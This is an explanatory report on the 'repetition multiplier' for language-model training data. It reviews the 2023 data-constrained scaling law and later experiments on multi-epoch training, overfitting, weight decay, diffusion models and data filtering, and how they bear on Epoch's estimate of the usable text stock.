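A developer who has used all the good text can train on it again. The repetition multiplier measures how much this adds, and Epoch based it on one set of experiments published in 2023. Later experiments mostly agree with those results for the first few epochs. Beyond that, the value of repetition depends heavily on the model's size and how developers train it.

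### The experiments of 2023

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. They drew the text from C4 and made each smaller training set a subset of the larger ones, so that runs differed in repetition but hardly in the kind of text. They always repeated the whole set and reshuffled it after each epoch. They measured the final loss, which is the error in predicting the next token, on text the model had not seen.

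Their most important comparison was between two models of 8.7 billion parameters that trained for equally long, one on 178 billion unique tokens once and the other on 44 billion four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. On the team's 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters also did about equally well with up to four epochs, but scores began to drop after that.

A 0.5% gap in loss corresponds to a much larger gap in data, because loss falls very slowly as text is added. With the coefficients that Muennighoff's team published, training on about 17% less fresh text would raise loss by the same 0.5%. The four epochs therefore had the same effect as training on about 148 billion fresh tokens, or 3.3 times the unique text.

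To cover all their runs, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a law in which every repeat is worth a little less than the one before:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and D' is the amount of fresh text that would give the same result. The constant R* sets how slowly repeats lose their value. The best fit was about 15, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. Dividing D' by U gives the repetition multiplier. For four epochs, R is 3:

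1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7

| Epochs | Multiplier | Value of the last epoch, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 42 | 15.0 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

The multiplier can't exceed 16, because all the repeats together are never worth more than 15 times the unique text.

### How Epoch chose its range

Villalobos and colleagues derived a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from this work. They don't explain the 3, but it may come from a simpler version of the law, in which repeated text loses value but surplus parameters do not. That version has an R* of 2.9 and fits the runs slightly worse. If this is the source, Epoch mistook R* for the maximum multiplier, which is R* + 1, or 3.9 in the simpler version and about 16 in the full one.

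Epoch then cut the top of the range from 15 to 5, arguing that 15 would take a very inefficient number of epochs and that developers typically use one to four. The first point is consistent with the law, under which a multiplier of 15 takes about 42 epochs. But one to four epochs give a multiplier of 1 to 3.7, while Epoch's range of 3 to 5 takes roughly three to six epochs, which is more repetition than was usual in 2024. The extra repetition is reasonable for an estimate of what the stock could support once fresh text runs short, though Epoch doesn't give this reason. The web summary's range of 2 to 5 starts lower, at two epochs.

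### What a repeat is worth in later experiments

In the 2023 law, the value of repeats comes from a formula fitted to all the runs at once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. For each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained a series of models for one epoch on increasing amounts of text. For any model trained on repeated text, they could then look up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss.

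A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text, in line with the 2023 law. Later epochs lost value faster than the law predicts. In separate runs on 1 billion unique tokens, four epochs were worth about as much as one epoch on 3.4 billion unique tokens for a model with 59 million parameters, and 2.8 billion for a model with 1 billion parameters. The law predicts 3.7 billion.

Chai and Xiong also worked out when the average repeat falls to half the value of fresh text:

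number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

Tokens per parameter here include repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 5.5 epochs. The first epoch counts in full and the other 4.5 count half, so the multiplier is:

1 + 4.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.3

At 300 tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives 10.6 epochs and a multiplier of 5.8.

The cut-off at half the value is arbitrary, but repetition stopped being useful at about the same point. In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, loss is lowest at five to six epochs for a fixed supply of 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens. Beyond that point, more computing power increased the predicted loss, whether it was used for more epochs or for a larger model within the sizes they tested.

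A multiplier of 3.3 is almost exactly the middle of the web summary's range. It is the right one to compare with Epoch's main forecast, which assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues put Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, at about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio. Chai and Xiong's formula gives a multiplier of 5.3 at that ratio, just above the top of Epoch's range.

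The increase with tokens per parameter is less certain than the figure for 20 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong report that Qin and colleagues found the opposite trend, also in 2026. The two teams calculated the value of repeats differently and trained their models with different settings, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for a large commercial model.

### When repetition makes a model worse

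Under the 2023 law, an extra epoch at worst adds nothing. In practice, models can start to memorise their training text and predict new text less well, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff's team saw this, for example, in models trained for 44 epochs, and left the clearest cases out of the fit. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single epoch, which the law cannot reproduce with any positive value of R*.

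The harm from repeating text depends on how much unique text the model has per parameter. On a fixed 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong instead gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near 4 at every size.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built the harm into a new law. They count repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form:

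penalty = P × repeats × parameters ÷ unique tokens

P is a constant that measures how easily a given way of training leads to overfitting. This law explained 95% of the variation in loss across the team's own repeated runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 law.

The two laws also differ on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and repetition. For 500 million unique tokens, the best choice under the 2023 law was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under a fuller version of the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model predicted new text clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 (lower is better). More computing power therefore doesn't always call for more repetition, and a developer who follows the new law may stop well short of six epochs, the top of Epoch's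 range.

Lovelace's team traced the disagreement to the coefficients in the 2023 law that describe training without repetition. Muennighoff's team had taken these from another group's models, and they fitted the team's own single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace's team replaced them, the 2023 data also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

### How the training recipe changes the multiplier

Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Chai and Xiong did not use it, so their multipliers may be too low for models trained with it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the standard strength cut P by about 70%. The stronger setting made models slightly worse after a single epoch, but better when there was enough computing power to repeat the text many times.

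The same team refitted the 2023 law to several sets of runs. The multipliers below follow from each value of R*:

| Runs | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 experiments, original fit | 15 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 16 |
| 2023 experiments, refitted in 2026 | 39 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 40 |
| 2026 experiments, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 2026 experiments, strong weight decay | 14 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 15 |

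The ceiling varies almost fivefold, while the multiplier for four epochs hardly changes. Epoch capped its range at 5, which avoided the part of the law that depends most on whose training runs are used. The high ceilings are doubtful anyway, since the law does not account for overfitting.

With unlimited computing, developers could get much more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss they could reach with only 200 million tokens. Their baseline already repeated the text, using the best number of epochs and model size. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual strength and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result.

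That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Both gains are in addition to what the baseline gets from repetition. But the five models together have 35 parameters for every unique token, whereas the usual rule is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At 35 parameters per token, the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens that Epoch's figures imply would require models with a combined 3,500 trillion parameters. The team later compressed a similar group of eight models into one small model that kept 83% of the improvement. The small model takes less compute to run, but producing it still requires training the whole group first.

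Diffusion language models tolerate far more repetition than ordinary language models. Ordinary models always predict the next token, while diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random places, so each epoch gives them new gaps to fill in the same text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each type and found that repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for diffusion models for up to 100 epochs. They put R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. For a diffusion model, 100 epochs on the same text therefore has about the same effect as one epoch on 90 times as much unique text.

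Epoch's estimate can't simply use a multiplier of 90, because that figure comes from comparing repeated text with fresh text for a diffusion model, and such models learn much less from a single epoch. On 100 million unique tokens, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65 after one epoch, compared with 7.07 for the ordinary model. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, and the best ordinary model reached 3.71 after 50. The diffusion model's best loss was thus about 4% lower, but reaching it took much more compute. Ordinary models may also be able to achieve some of this gain, because Prabhudesai and colleagues came close to the diffusion result by training an ordinary model on the same text with its tokens in 16 different orders.

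Models did much worse when Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row than when they trained the models on the whole collection before repeating any of it. With repetition, computer code also lost its value sooner than ordinary prose.

The effective stock therefore depends on how models are trained as well as on how much text the web holds. With Chai and Xiong's multipliers, the same 100 trillion usable tokens are equivalent to about 330 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter and 580 trillion at 300. Bryant and Liu (2026) similarly warn in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the constants in their own law, which also accounts for overfitting, hold only for one family of models, one kind of training data and one training recipe.

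### Filtering more or repeating less

Epoch multiplies the usable share by the repetition multiplier as if they were separate facts. In practice, a developer chooses them together. Starting from Epoch's raw stock of 510 trillion tokens, two very different choices give nearly the same result:

- **Best 10%, four epochs:** 51 trillion × 3.7 ≈ 190 trillion
- **Best 40%, one epoch:** 204 trillion × 1 = 204 trillion

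Both use 204 trillion training tokens, so training a model of a given size requires the same compute with either. The first has better text but less variety.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that models trained on 44 billion tokens of filtered C4 text, repeated for almost two epochs to reach 84 billion, scored better than models that saw 84 billion tokens of unfiltered text once. They also tried making up for missing text with Python code, which could replace up to half of the training text without lowering scores on language tasks. Epoch's multiplier doesn't include any gain from filtering or adding code.

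Under the 2023 law, a fifth epoch on the best text is worth 0.79 as much as fresh text of the same quality, and a sixteenth only 0.38. After enough repeats, training on a new page of mediocre text improves the model more than training on a good page again. Developers with more computing power should therefore filter less strictly, which raises the share of text they can use and reduces the need for repetition.

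Villalobos and colleagues remark in a footnote that using the rest of the text seems no better than repeating the best 10%, but their ranges for the usable share and the gain from repetition don't reflect this. The low end of the usable share comes partly from pruning experiments that already involved repetition, so multiplying it by the full gain from repetition counts some of the benefit twice.

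A low share should usually go with a high multiplier, and vice versa. This makes the extreme combinations less likely, but it narrows the range for the effective stock only slightly because most of the uncertainty comes from the page count.

### The distance to frontier training

All these experiments are far smaller than the training runs Epoch's estimate is about. The table gives the largest scale in each study's main experiments.

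| Experiments | Largest model, in parameters | Most unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 law | 8.7 billion | 178 billion |
| Value of a repeat | 2 billion | about 100 billion |
| Overfitting penalty | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Unlimited computing | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Diffusion models | 2.5 billion | 100 million |

The largest known training sets of mid-2024 had over 80 times as many tokens as the largest of these. Muennighoff's biggest models took about 10^22 arithmetic operations to train, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, took around 5 × 10^25, about 5,000 times as many.

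Training on the whole stock of 100 trillion usable tokens for 5.5 epochs, at 20 tokens per parameter, implies a model with about 28 trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the table. One result suggests that the multiplier might still apply at such sizes. Chai and Xiong kept tokens per parameter constant and repeated half of the training text eight times. On web text, repetition did a third less harm to a model with 1.2 billion parameters than to one with 45 million.
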